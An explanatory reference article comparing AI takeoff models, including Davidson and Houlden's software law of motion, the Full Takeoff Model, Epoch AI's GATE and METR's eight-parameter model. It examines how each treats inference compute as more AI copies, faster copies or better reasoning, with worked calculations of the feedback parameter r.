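# How AI takeoff models represent researcher quality bought with inference compute

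## The feedback loop and the ways to spend inference compute

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities grow once AI systems contribute to AI research. It builds on economists' models of research, in which people improve a technology and find each improvement harder than the last. AI is unusual because the technology can take over the research. Better AI software then provides more research labour, which produces still better software. Forecasters use takeoff models to work out whether this loop speeds up or dies away, and how quickly.

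Any such model needs a rule for converting computer chips into research labour. Running a trained AI system takes inference compute, and a lab with a fixed amount of it can run many copies briefly or fewer copies for longer. For example, with enough compute for ten billion tokens (the word-pieces that a language model reads and writes), the lab could run a million copies of an AI researcher that each spend ten thousand tokens on one research question, or ten thousand copies that each spend a million. Which option speeds up AI research more depends on how much the extra reasoning improves the answers.

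Most models of an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, represent AIs becoming more numerous, although people who use the term usually picture AIs getting smarter. Ho and Whitfill point this out in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, and add that even infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact.

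### The loop

A partial version of the loop, with people still in it, is already running. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.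 The doubled pace is also a total, so it doesn't show how much of the help came from running many AI instances and how much from longer reasoning in each.

Most of the theory concerns a later stage, when AI systems do all of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) introduces the dynamics with a toy model in which identical AI workers each write one paper a month. The papers reduce the compute each worker needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. The lab starts with one worker, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months it has two workers.

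What happens next depends on how many papers the next doubling takes. If it takes six, two workers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four workers need four and a half months. Each doubling is slower than the last, so the process fizzles even though the workforce keeps growing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, two workers finish it in a month and a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps growing by the same ratio, each later doubling is shorter than the last. The toy model then has infinitely many doublings in the first eight months, which is a sign that it leaves out physical limits. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before. Forethought calls the runaway case on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion.

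In the toy model a worker never gets any better at research. Efficiency buys more workers and nothing else.

### The law of motion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, replace the papers with a standard equation from growth economics. Their scenario starts when a company deploys AI that can do the work of every one of its researchers, and they hold the company's compute constant from then on. Software progress has two inputs, cognitive labour and compute for running experiments. With the scaling constants folded together, the law of motion is:

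dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L = d · S

Here S is the level of AI software, L is research labour, C is experiment compute, R is the research input that labour and experiments produce together, and a and d are constants. The model's behaviour depends mainly on three exponents.

- λ captures crowding among parallel workers. If λ were 1, doubling the research input would double the pace. At 0.6 it raises the pace by only about half, because people working at the same time duplicate effort and wait for one another.
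- α is labour's share. It sets how much of the research input comes from thinking, with the remainder coming from experiments.
- β captures ideas getting harder to find. The higher it is, the more each advance in software slows the next one.

The third equation closes the loop by making research labour proportional to software. For that to hold, Davidson and Houlden have to define a doubling of software as an improvement that is as useful as running twice as many copies on the same compute. An improvement that makes each AI researcher cleverer has to be converted into this unit by estimating how many extra copies it is worth.

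Substituting the second and third equations into the first, and dividing by S, gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = constant × S^(λα − β) × C^(λ(1−α))

Since C is fixed, everything turns on the exponent λα − β. The first term in it is the boost from having more labour, after discounts for crowding and for labour's limited share. The second is the drag from harder ideas. Davidson and Houlden give names to two combinations:

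p = λα and r = λα/β

Doubling the number of copies multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, where p is the parallel exponent. The software feedback parameter r is the ratio of the boost to the drag, p/β, so the exponent on S can also be written p(1 − 1/r). When r is above 1, this exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. When r is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows, and when r equals 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate.

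The same r can be observed before any AI does research. When human research labour grows at a steady rate and experiment compute stays fixed, software can grow steadily only if boost and drag cancel, that is, if λα times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software. Software's growth rate divided by labour's is then λα/β, or r. Cumulative research input grows at the same rate as steadily growing labour, so r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Historical records of researchers and algorithms can therefore provide evidence about r.

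As medians Davidson and Houlden take α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. So p = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and r = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. Their rule for how one doubling time follows from the last is:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

At the median values, the exponent is −0.05, so each doubling takes 96.6% as long as the one before. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation initially makes progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11.4 days. The table continues the sequence for their median r and for half and twice that value, which they also simulate. The figures were calculated for this reference, with p at 0.3 and r held constant.

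| Doubling | r = 0.6 | r = 1.2 | r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.4 days | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| 2nd | 13.1 days | 11.0 days | 10.1 days |
| 6th | 22.8 days | 9.6 days | 6.2 days |
| 11th | 45.6 days | 8.1 days | 3.4 days |
| 21st | 182 days | 5.7 days | 1.0 day |

An r of 1.2 is above the threshold, but it produces only gradual acceleration. Software has to double twenty times, a roughly millionfold improvement, before the pace of improvement doubles. Most of the speed-up in the median case comes from the eightfold jump at the start.

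Davidson and Houlden let r fall as software improves. They assume software has a ceiling and subtract a fixed amount from r at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling (own calculation), and progress slows from there. They are also very unsure where r starts. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. From this and similar ranges for the other parameters, they conclude that the loop will probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and that it has about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. They describe their analysis as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

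The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and p determines how sharply the pace changes. Forethought gives an example without crowding that starts with a one-month doubling time and an r of 0.7, where each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. With p at 0.3 and the same r, each would take only 9% longer (own calculation). Crowding therefore makes the pace change more gradually, whether progress is slowing down or speeding up.

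The treatment of experiments is more contentious. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a simpler law in which labour is the only input and r is λ/β, but warns that this overstates the case for runaway growth if experiments matter a good deal. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of the research input at about two thirds, so holding compute fixed cuts their estimates of λ/β by a factor of three, to below 1 in every case. With α set to one third and λ and β unchanged, Davidson and Houlden's law gives an r of 0.8 instead of 1.2 (own calculation). But Davidson and Houlden would adjust β as well, because they think the best evidence is about r itself and let β take whatever value fits. The disagreement is therefore partly about which quantity the historical record determines.

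A further worry is that the equation multiplies powers of labour and compute, which implies that enough labour can always make up for scarce experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a formula in which labour and compute complement each other more strongly. With its substitution parameter at −0.2 and compute fixed, even unlimited labour speeds up progress only about thirtyfold. Davidson and Houlden's law has no such cap. At their medians, a millionfold increase in copies would make progress 63 times faster (own calculation), and a large enough increase would raise the pace to any level. Ho and Whitfill find such an unlimited speed-up implausible, since experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to come in sequence.

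### Training efficiency and runtime efficiency

The law of motion represents software as a single number, but a lab can improve two different things, training efficiency and runtime efficiency. Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. Runtime efficiency is how little compute a model of a given capability needs to do a given amount of work.

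Only runtime efficiency produces copies directly. If a model needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many instances. When training efficiency improves, a lab can either train an equally good model with less compute or use its full budget to train a better one. Forethought's examples are GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly a cheaper GPT-3.5, and GPT-4, which was a more capable successor. Forethought observes that developers get much more excited about the second kind of release. Modellers often track this second route with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by training efficiency.

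Training efficiency and runtime efficiency tend to improve together, though not one for one. Davidson and Houlden illustrate the link with DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which found that a lab with a fixed training budget does best to scale model size and training data equally. Suppose a new method gets the same performance from a model 1/Z the size. Running the model takes 1/Z as much compute. Training it takes 1/Z² as much, because the model needs 1/Z as much data and each piece of data takes 1/Z as much compute to process. A fourfold gain in training efficiency would then bring a twofold gain in runtime efficiency. Other kinds of improvement help training and running about equally, so Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold training gain brings a runtime gain of two to four times.

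Most of the measurements are of training efficiency. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. According to a note in the essay, a larger number of AIs would come from inference efficiency, which is a separate quantity. Forethought estimates that training and inference efficiency each double about every six months. Its inference estimate relies on the falling price of using language models, which also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

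Epoch AI's much-cited estimate of r for computer vision is based on training efficiency, but the feedback loop in its law of motion depends on how much research the AI produces when it runs on a given amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden connect the two by converting capability gains into equivalent copies, and their median r of 1.2 depends on that conversion.

### Copies, speed and reasoning

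A lab can get a better AI researcher through better training, or get better work from the model it already has by giving it more inference compute per task. This extra compute competes with everything else the lab could do with the same chips. Broadly, the lab can use them to run more copies, run copies faster, or have each copy do more reasoning.

The large numbers come from running many copies, because training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one instance of it. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that the hardware needed to train a frontier system could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that within a few years the number would be many millions. That estimate assumes that labs use efficiency gains to add copies rather than to speed each one up.

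Inference compute can also be used to make AI researchers faster, and most scenarios include some speedup. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and fifty times faster. If generating a token takes the same compute at either speed, that compute could instead run ten million copies at human speed (own calculation).

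Davidson and Houlden's starting point shows why the division matters. They define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. In a simple estimate of the resulting speed-up they treat the two factors separately:

30 times more copies: 30^(αλ) = 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8 times the pace

30 times more speed: 30^α = 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5 times the pace

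Extra copies have an exponent of αλ because they crowd one another and because labour has only a limited share in research. A faster worker avoids the crowding, since one researcher who does thirty days' thinking in a day can build each step on the one before, with no colleagues to duplicate or wait for. Experiments run no faster, however, so α still applies. Together, the extra copies and the extra speed give a speed-up of about 15. If the 900-fold increase in labour had come entirely from copies at human speed, the same exponents would give only 7.7 (own calculation). Davidson and Houlden settle on a lower median of 8 for the initial jump, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easier gains before full automation.

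More reasoning means more thinking on each task, with the same number of workers thinking at the same speed. A copy can follow a longer chain of reasoning before it commits to an experiment, or make many attempts and keep the best. The reasoning budget is the inference compute per researcher per task, relative to some baseline. It overlaps with speed. A copy that thinks thirty times as fast as a human can finish thirty tasks in the time a person needs for one, or use that time to put thirty times as much thought into a single task. The chips do the same work in both cases, so a modeller who counts only tokens per second cannot tell them apart.

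A lab may not be able to set the reasoning budget freely, even once it has the copies. Forethought raises the possibility that the first systems able to do all AI research will need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second from a human expert. Ten million AI systems would then do the work of only a few thousand people, because each would need a large reasoning budget just to be an adequate researcher. Forethought expects the compute required to fall quickly as software improves.

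Davidson and Houlden's exponents also allow a comparison between running a million copies that reason briefly and ten thousand that reason a hundred times as much. Going from a million copies to ten thousand divides the pace of progress by 100^0.3, or about 4 (own calculation). If the lab could turn the freed compute entirely into speed, it would gain a factor of 100^0.5, or 10, for a net pace two and a half times as fast, provided that the hardware can run a copy at that speed. If it instead puts the compute into longer reasoning at ordinary speed, the ten thousand researchers have to be good enough to raise the pace fourfold to make up for the smaller number of copies. The law of motion has no term that determines whether they would be that good.

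## Models that turn cheaper inference into more copies

Two years before that law of motion appeared, Davidson (2023) built the Full Takeoff Model, a much larger model that also measures AI labour in copies. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* estimates the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. The median across simulations was about three years. This forecast is now out of date because it assumed that the algorithms for training human-level AI double in efficiency every two and a half years, whereas Davidson and Houlden start from three months (though they count a doubling differently). Epoch AI still drew on the model's method for turning chips into workers when it built the GATE model in 2025.

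One way to compare these models is to suppose that the cost of running an existing AI system halves overnight and nothing else about the system changes.

### The Full Takeoff Model

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute using a constant elasticity of substitution formula, which determines how far more of one input can make up for less of another. In software research, compute for experiments replaces capital. The number of tasks AI can perform at each time step depends on the largest training run so far. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a run of 10^32 operations (at 2020 levels of algorithmic efficiency) produces AI that can perform 20% of tasks, and a run of 10^36 produces AI that can perform all of them, which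 Davidson calls AGI.

To automate a task, AI must be able to perform it and have enough compute to do it at the scale required. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of an AI that can do half of all tasks but has automated almost nothing, because there is only enough compute to run one copy. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion "similarly productive" emails a day before it can replace them. The number of AI workers is therefore the compute available for running AI divided by the compute one AI needs.

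Halving the running cost therefore doubles the AI labour on every automated task. How much that is worth depends on the tasks that people still do. Davidson explains this with a simplified case in which AI has automated half of all tasks. People move to the other half and double their output there, and AI at least keeps pace on its own half. With Davidson's best guess for how badly the remaining tasks hold things up, total output is:

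output = [½ · a^(−½) + ½ · h^(−½)]^(−2)

Here a is AI labour per automated task and h is human labour per remaining task, both relative to the level before automation. When both equal 2, output has doubled. If running costs then halve, a rises to 4 and output grows by 37%. The next halving adds 30% and the one after that 23% (own calculation). Even unlimited copies would raise output to only four times its level at a = h = 2, because h stays at 2.

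Davidson also lets runtime compute raise the quality of each copy by making up for missing training. A model that generates many answers and submits the best one often does as well as a model with far more training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which picking the best of 100 solutions to maths problems helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A lab could therefore perhaps stop at a tenth of the training run that AGI requires and give the resulting model 100 times the thinking time. At that ratio, if the cost of running the model halved and the lab used the whole saving for longer thinking, it could make do with a training run about 30% smaller (own calculation). A footnote to the summary uses a more generous ratio, at which 100 times the runtime compute makes up for a hundredfold shortfall in training, and the same saving would cut the training run in half.

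Longer thinking can replace only a limited amount of training, and this limit probably matters more than the price of inference. Under Davidson's best-guess requirements, by the time a lab could train AGI, there would be enough compute to run about ten trillion copies, compared with the tens of thousands of people who work on the software of leading AI systems. With that much runtime compute, the lab would soon reach the limit. Davidson guesses that trading runtime compute for training compute could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of ten to a thousand, possibly more. In his best-guess scenario, including this trade-off brings full automation forward by about five years.

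One reviewer thought this trade-off deserved much more prominence. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the version under review had it switched off, even though the results were very sensitive to it and labs would surely use it. The reviewer's own theoretical analysis put the limit at about a thousandfold. The reviewer also raised an early objection to treating longer reasoning as cheaper compute, doubting that a single efficiency number could represent chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The reviewer compared chain of thought to a person moving from intuition to deliberate reasoning.

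The trade-off allows earlier automation because longer thinking lets an undertrained model reach the standard at which a task counts as automated. This is a real gain in quality, but the framework represents no further gain once an AI can perform 100% of tasks as well as a human professional. Any additional runtime compute then becomes additional workers. Davidson states that the framework can predict when AI's cognitive output will exceed that of ten billion people, but not when AI will become superhuman at persuasion.

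### GATE

*GATE* (2025) is Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the world economy, and it writes the exchange between training and inference as an equation. A hypothetical planner divides effective compute between the two so as to maximise people's consumption over the long run. Training compute adds to the largest training run, C_T. Inference can then stretch what the trained model is able to do:

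capability = C_T × ι^(1/m)

The inference multiplier ι is the runtime compute a model may use on a task, as a multiple of the minimum, and m sets the exchange rate between inference and training compute. *GATE* assumes m is between 1 and 2, so 10 to 100 times as much inference compute can replace 10 times as much training compute. In its worked example, with m at 2 and a maximum multiplier of 100, a model trained with 10^30 operations can match the capability of one trained with 10^31. More inference cannot raise its capability above that level.

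A second pair of equations determines the number of "digital workers" on each task:

digital workers = runtime compute for the task ÷ requirement per worker

requirement per worker = max(1, training the task calls for ÷ C_T)^m × minimum running cost

A task within reach of the trained model needs only the minimum inference compute. A harder task needs extra compute as a penalty, which the table shows for the same example. The figures were calculated for this reference with a fixed minimum, although the minimum also rises with the task's difficulty.

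| Training the task calls for | Compute per worker | Workers from a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 or less | 1× | 100 |
| 2 × 10^30 | 4× | 25 |
| 5 × 10^30 | 25× | 4 |
| 10^31 | 100× | 1 |
| More than 10^31 | Out of reach | 0 |

Halving the minimum compute needed for inference doubles every figure in the last column except the zero. The limit of what AI can do does not change, because the training run and the maximum multiplier are the same. Some tasks that AI could already do, but only with too much compute, may become worth automating, and the planner may later shift compute between training and inference.

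In *GATE*, using more compute per task can let AI do a task it would otherwise fail, but it doesn't improve work that is already adequate. The paper illustrates the value of inference with a chess engine that finds better moves by searching deeper, even after it has surpassed every human player. In the model's production function, however, digital workers add one for one to human workers on the same task. If the planner uses ten times as much compute on a task that AI can already do, the economy gets ten times as many digital workers, but the quality of each worker's output stays the same.

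The equation for software progress in *GATE* takes money invested in research as its input and doesn't track human or AI researchers separately. Cheaper inference raises economic output, and the planner can invest some of the extra output in research, but making a lab's AI researchers twice as good would have no direct effect on its software. This simplification is reasonable in a model of the whole economy, but it is a serious gap for anyone using the model to study what happens inside an AI lab.

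In *Comments from Ryan*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, called some of its assumptions fatal because they amounted to ignoring superhuman performance, whether in speed or in quality. He also asked whether including inference compute changed the results. The equations suggest a partial answer. Inference compute can allow some tasks to be automated earlier, with up to ten times less training compute in the example above, and beyond that it determines the size of the workforce. Epoch AI presents the model's outputs as conditional on its assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and acknowledges that under the default settings 20% of world output immediately goes to AI.

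### METR's eight-parameter model

The smallest of these models goes back inside the lab. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026 by Thomas Kwa, took about fifteen hours to build and write up. It has eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model on which Kwa based it. Two equations do the work. They appear here in a slightly rearranged form, with p for the exponent on labour because it plays the same part as the parallel exponent:

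dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^p · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f / (1 − f) = (C · S / E)^v

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases with further gains in effective compute. People work only on the tasks that AI has not automated, so when AI has automated 90% of all the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour as before.

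The first equation doesn't include the number of AI copies. METR assumes that no task can substitute for another and that AI is never the slow part of an automated task, so human labour is always the bottleneck. If running costs halve and the AI gets no more capable, the lab has twice as many copies but research goes no faster. Cheaper inference therefore matters less in this model than in the other two.

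The model assumes that training and runtime efficiency improve at the same rate, so running costs never fall alone. A doubling of S gives both cheaper copies and a more capable AI, but only the added capability has any effect. With each parameter at the middle of its range and 37.5% of tasks automated, a doubling raises the automated share to about 43% and speeds up research by 2%. At 99% automation, it speeds up research by 5% (own calculations).

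Kwa describes most of the inputs as educated guesses. In the model, software efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026, when AI had automated between a quarter and a half of research tasks. Labour accounts for 12–35% of the combined exponent on labour and compute. Until 2029, the number of researchers doubles every year and compute grows 2.6-fold a year, then both grow more slowly. The date of 99% automation depends most on v and on β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find.

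The median date for more than 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, although the note's list of observations gives mid-2032. Kwa puts little weight on the exact date. By 2035 the simulations typically show research output 300 to 3,000 times higher. They do not include superhuman research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments that exceeds the best human's. Kwa treats early research taste as part of the planning that goes into coding and leaves out the later kind, so he offers the results as a guide to when automation arrives, not to how fast progress is afterwards. METR says takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste made research far more efficient.

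The forecast is ten months old and already looks slow. A later post by Kwa discusses Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. Merged code is a poor measure of research progress, since a lab can produce much more code without learning much more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, which is compatible with a median in 2032. The post's biggest surprises also concern large software tasks that are easy to check and need little original thinking, where judgement matters least.

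The doubled pace of improvement at Anthropic, which METR tentatively attributed mostly to AI, is a harder test for the February model. With the model's parameters at the middle of their ranges, AI would have automated a little over half of research tasks by October 2026, but doubling the pace would require automating about 96%, or 86% with the highest labour exponent in the ranges (own calculations). The comparison is rough because METR's estimate is so uncertain. But if the pace has about doubled, either AI has automated much more than the model predicts or it helps in ways that the model leaves out, such as through better judgement.

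### The case for counting copies

Copies are practical to model because analysts can estimate their number by dividing the total compute of a lab's chips by the compute one copy uses. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. With a parallel exponent of 0.3, a tenfold error in the number of copies changes the predicted pace of research only by a factor of two (own calculation).

Researcher quality has no such natural unit, so a modeller who includes it has to guess more numbers. METR notes that research taste adds about six parameters to the AI Futures Model, and that changing a single parameter elsewhere in that model can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A smaller model is easier to understand and criticize. But leaving out research taste is also a guess, because it in effect sets the benefit of better taste to zero. The narrower range of results that follows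 isn't evidence that the benefit is small.

Counting copies works best near the point where AI first replaces people. Davidson's definition requires the billion emails to be "similarly productive", so it holds quality equal at the moment of automation. Counting becomes less accurate when AI systems exceed that standard by different amounts. Suppose two labs each run a million AI researchers that produce the same number of tokens per second, and the labs have equal compute for experiments. Researchers learn something useful from one experiment in five at the first lab and one in ten at the second. The first lab learns twice as much from the same compute, but a count of copies treats the two workforces as equal.

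The size of this omission depends on how much of research progress comes from experiments, which account for most of it in METR's model. With parameters at the middle of their ranges, doubling the human workforce speeds up research by 16%, while doubling the compute for experiments speeds it up by 61% (own calculation). If better judgement doubled what researchers learned from each experiment, it would speed up research about as much as doubling the compute for experiments, without any extra copies or chips.

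## Converting smarter researchers into equivalent copies

Davidson and Houlden convert better judgement into the number of extra copies that would speed up research by the same amount. Suppose two labs have the same number of AI researchers, but better judgement makes one lab's research 50% faster. At Davidson and Houlden's median parallel exponent of 0.3, the other lab would need about four times as many copies to match that pace (own calculation). That is about two doublings of copies, which Davidson and Houlden count as two doublings of software.

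The approach goes back to Davidson's earlier *Takeoff speeds report*, which expresses the combined output of people and AI as the number of remote human workers who would add the same value. If people and AI together make as much software progress in a month as 1,000 people could make without AI, their output is 1,000 worker equivalents. Davidson liked that the unit covers people and AI jointly, since each makes the other more productive and it is hard to say what either contributes alone. He also warned that measures of this kind risk involving "made-up concepts derived from a growth model".

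### What counts as a doubling

In the law of motion, an improvement counts as one doubling of software if it is as useful as running twice as many copies on the same compute, whether it makes the AI cheaper, faster or more capable. If an improvement multiplies the pace by m, its value follows from the definition:

doublings of software = log₂(m) / p

Because the conversion divides by the parallel exponent p, the same improvement is equivalent to more copies when p is lower, meaning that copies get in one another's way more. A 50% speed-up is equivalent to having about four times as many copies if p is 0.3. At the ends of Davidson and Houlden's range, 0.15 and 0.6, it is equivalent to about 15 times and twice as many, respectively (own calculation). Greenblatt made a similar point when discussing Davidson's estimates, saying that gains in capability seem especially important if a modeller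 applies a large penalty to parallel work.

### The conversion factor

The best historical data are about training efficiency, so Davidson and Houlden need an exchange rate between training efficiency and copies. They imagine a lab that doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a model with twice the effective compute. The conversion factor is the number of doublings of copies that would be equally useful. A footnote in their paper builds it from two effects:

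- The better model does more useful work for each unit of runtime compute. Call the number of times this output doubles N.
- The new algorithm also cuts the compute needed to run that model by a factor of √2, which is half a doubling of runtime efficiency.

conversion factor = N + ½

The half matches the Chinchilla case, in which a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a twofold gain in inference efficiency. It is the cautious choice because other kinds of improvement help training and inference about equally. Evidence from image recognition also supports a larger figure. OpenAI found that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance fell 18-fold in five years, which means efficiency doubled every 15 months, and suggested that training and inference efficiency might improve at similar rates. If they did, the conversion factor would be N + 1.

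Most of the factor comes from N, which is much harder to measure. Davidson and Houlden estimate a conversion factor of about 1.7 from toy machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Subtracting the 0.5 for cheaper running leaves an N of 1.2 or 2.0 (own calculation). They put more weight on the experiments and settle on a factor of 2. At that factor, capability accounts for three quarters of the value of better training, and cheaper running accounts for one quarter.

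For both figures, they cite the additional appendices of Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds. They do not name the experiments or the productivity studies, and they give no range for the factor itself. The report's date suggests that the evidence predates reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024 and are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Neither kind of evidence comes from AI systems doing AI research. Davidson describes the method as looking at how much a small increase in capability raises productivity today, then finding the increase in parallel copies that would raise it by the same amount.

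The model also uses this factor to estimate how quickly software has recently been doubling. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and shorten this to six to allow for improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to three because they count one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. The three-month figure therefore depends partly on a judgement about how much capability is worth. To start their simulations, they divide it by the initial speed-up from full automation.

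### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden reach their median value of r, the software feedback parameter, by adjusting a single historical estimate five times.

| Step | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | Starting value | 1.4 |
| More capable models | 1.4 × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training enhancements | 2.8 × 1.45 | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | Judgement | 3 |
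| No growth in the scale of hardware | 3 × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsening by 2030 | 1.7 − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The starting value comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), in which Epoch AI estimated how fast efficiency in computer vision grew relative to research effort. Forethought explains that Epoch AI measured effort by counting the distinct authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. The 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, and Forethought notes that it would be wider if the average quality of those authors had changed. The same approach gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Forethought considers all four less relevant to frontier AI. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggests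 that r for language models is at least as high as for computer vision, but Davidson and Houlden make no adjustment for this.

The conversion factor then doubles r to 2.8, the largest upward step in the chain.

Post-training enhancements, which are improvements made after the main training run, raise r to about 4. They include fine-tuning, better prompts and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages. Forethought had earlier suggested that these enhancements might double r. It cited Anthropic's informal estimate that they improved language models as much as tripling training compute every year would, close to the 2.8-fold yearly gain from more efficient algorithms. Davidson and Houlden choose a smaller factor of 1.45 because returns may diminish strongly while the underlying model stays the same.

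The next two steps remove the help that researchers got from growing compute. Each year, more chips let them run more experiments of a given size, but that growth stops in the scenario. Davidson and Houlden take off only a quarter, because the most informative experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and labs can't run more of those than before. Post-training work also depends less on large experiments.

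Larger hardware may also have helped by giving researchers new algorithms to find. Some algorithms work only above a certain scale, so each increase in scale could bring a new set of easy discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* distinguishes scale-independent algorithms, which save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, from scale-dependent ones, whose savings vary with the size of the run. If much of past progress was scale-dependent, a lab with fixed hardware should expect less progress.

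To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress in image recognition. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI's analysis found a doubling every nine months. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by the ratio, 9/16. This ratio is a rough guide because the studies also differ in method and period, with OpenAI's data ending in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022. OpenAI cautioned that it had few data points, on only a few tasks. Davidson and Houlden add that efficiency might improve slightly faster at a fixed hardware scale than at a fixed capability, since the hardware needed for a fixed capability shrinks over time.

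The last step accounts for software getting closer to its limits before AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden assume that about ten tenfold improvements remain and that r falls to zero in equal steps, so each improvement lowers r by 0.17. They expect three by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5. But the estimate of ten counts only the improvements that remain once AI can do all the research. Adding the three earlier ones to the total makes each step smaller and leaves r at 1.3 (own calculation), a small difference given how uncertain the whole calculation is.

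The final value is proportional to the conversion factor, because the amount subtracted at the end of the table is itself a proportion of r. Greenblatt's separate estimate also depends on the factor. He revised that estimate after a reanalysis by the forum user deep, in *All of deep's Comments + Replies*. He assumed that the algorithms behind language models become 3.5 times as efficient each year while a weighted mix of research labour and compute grows 2.3-fold, and he gave labour a share of 0.6. Following a comment by Davidson, he also assumed that the gain in labour efficiency is the square of the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is equivalent to a conversion factor of 2. This gave an r of 1.8, which would have been 0.9 without the squaring (own calculation). Because both estimates depend on the conversion factor, they don't count as independent support for it, even though they use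 different data on algorithms.

### Whether the running cost of reasoning is subtracted

Davidson and Houlden count "inference-time techniques like o1" as software. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model, and they cite it as an example of what post-training can achieve. Reasoning models therefore affect r through the factor of 1.45.

A model that reasons at length uses more compute on each task, so a lab can run fewer copies of it. The definition of a doubling accounts for this by comparing improvements on the same compute. Suppose a new method makes each copy use ten times as much compute, but would make research four times as fast if the number of copies stayed the same. The lab can run only a tenth as many copies, which halves the pace, so research ends up twice as fast as before. That is as useful as ten times as many copies, or 3.3 doublings of software.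 A modeller who ignored the extra compute would count a hundred times as many copies, or 6.7 doublings (own calculation).

The capability step handles this correctly, since N measures output per unit of runtime compute. The post-training step has nothing comparable. Davidson and Houlden explain the 1.45 by weighing the benefit of faster thinking against diminishing returns, but do not discuss models that think for longer. Anthropic's estimate has the same gap, because Anthropic expresses the benefit as an equivalent amount of training compute and omits the compute needed to run the improved model. The 1.45 may include some informal allowance for runtime compute, but its size is unknown. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they don't separate post-training from pre-training improvements, or gains in capability from gains in inference.

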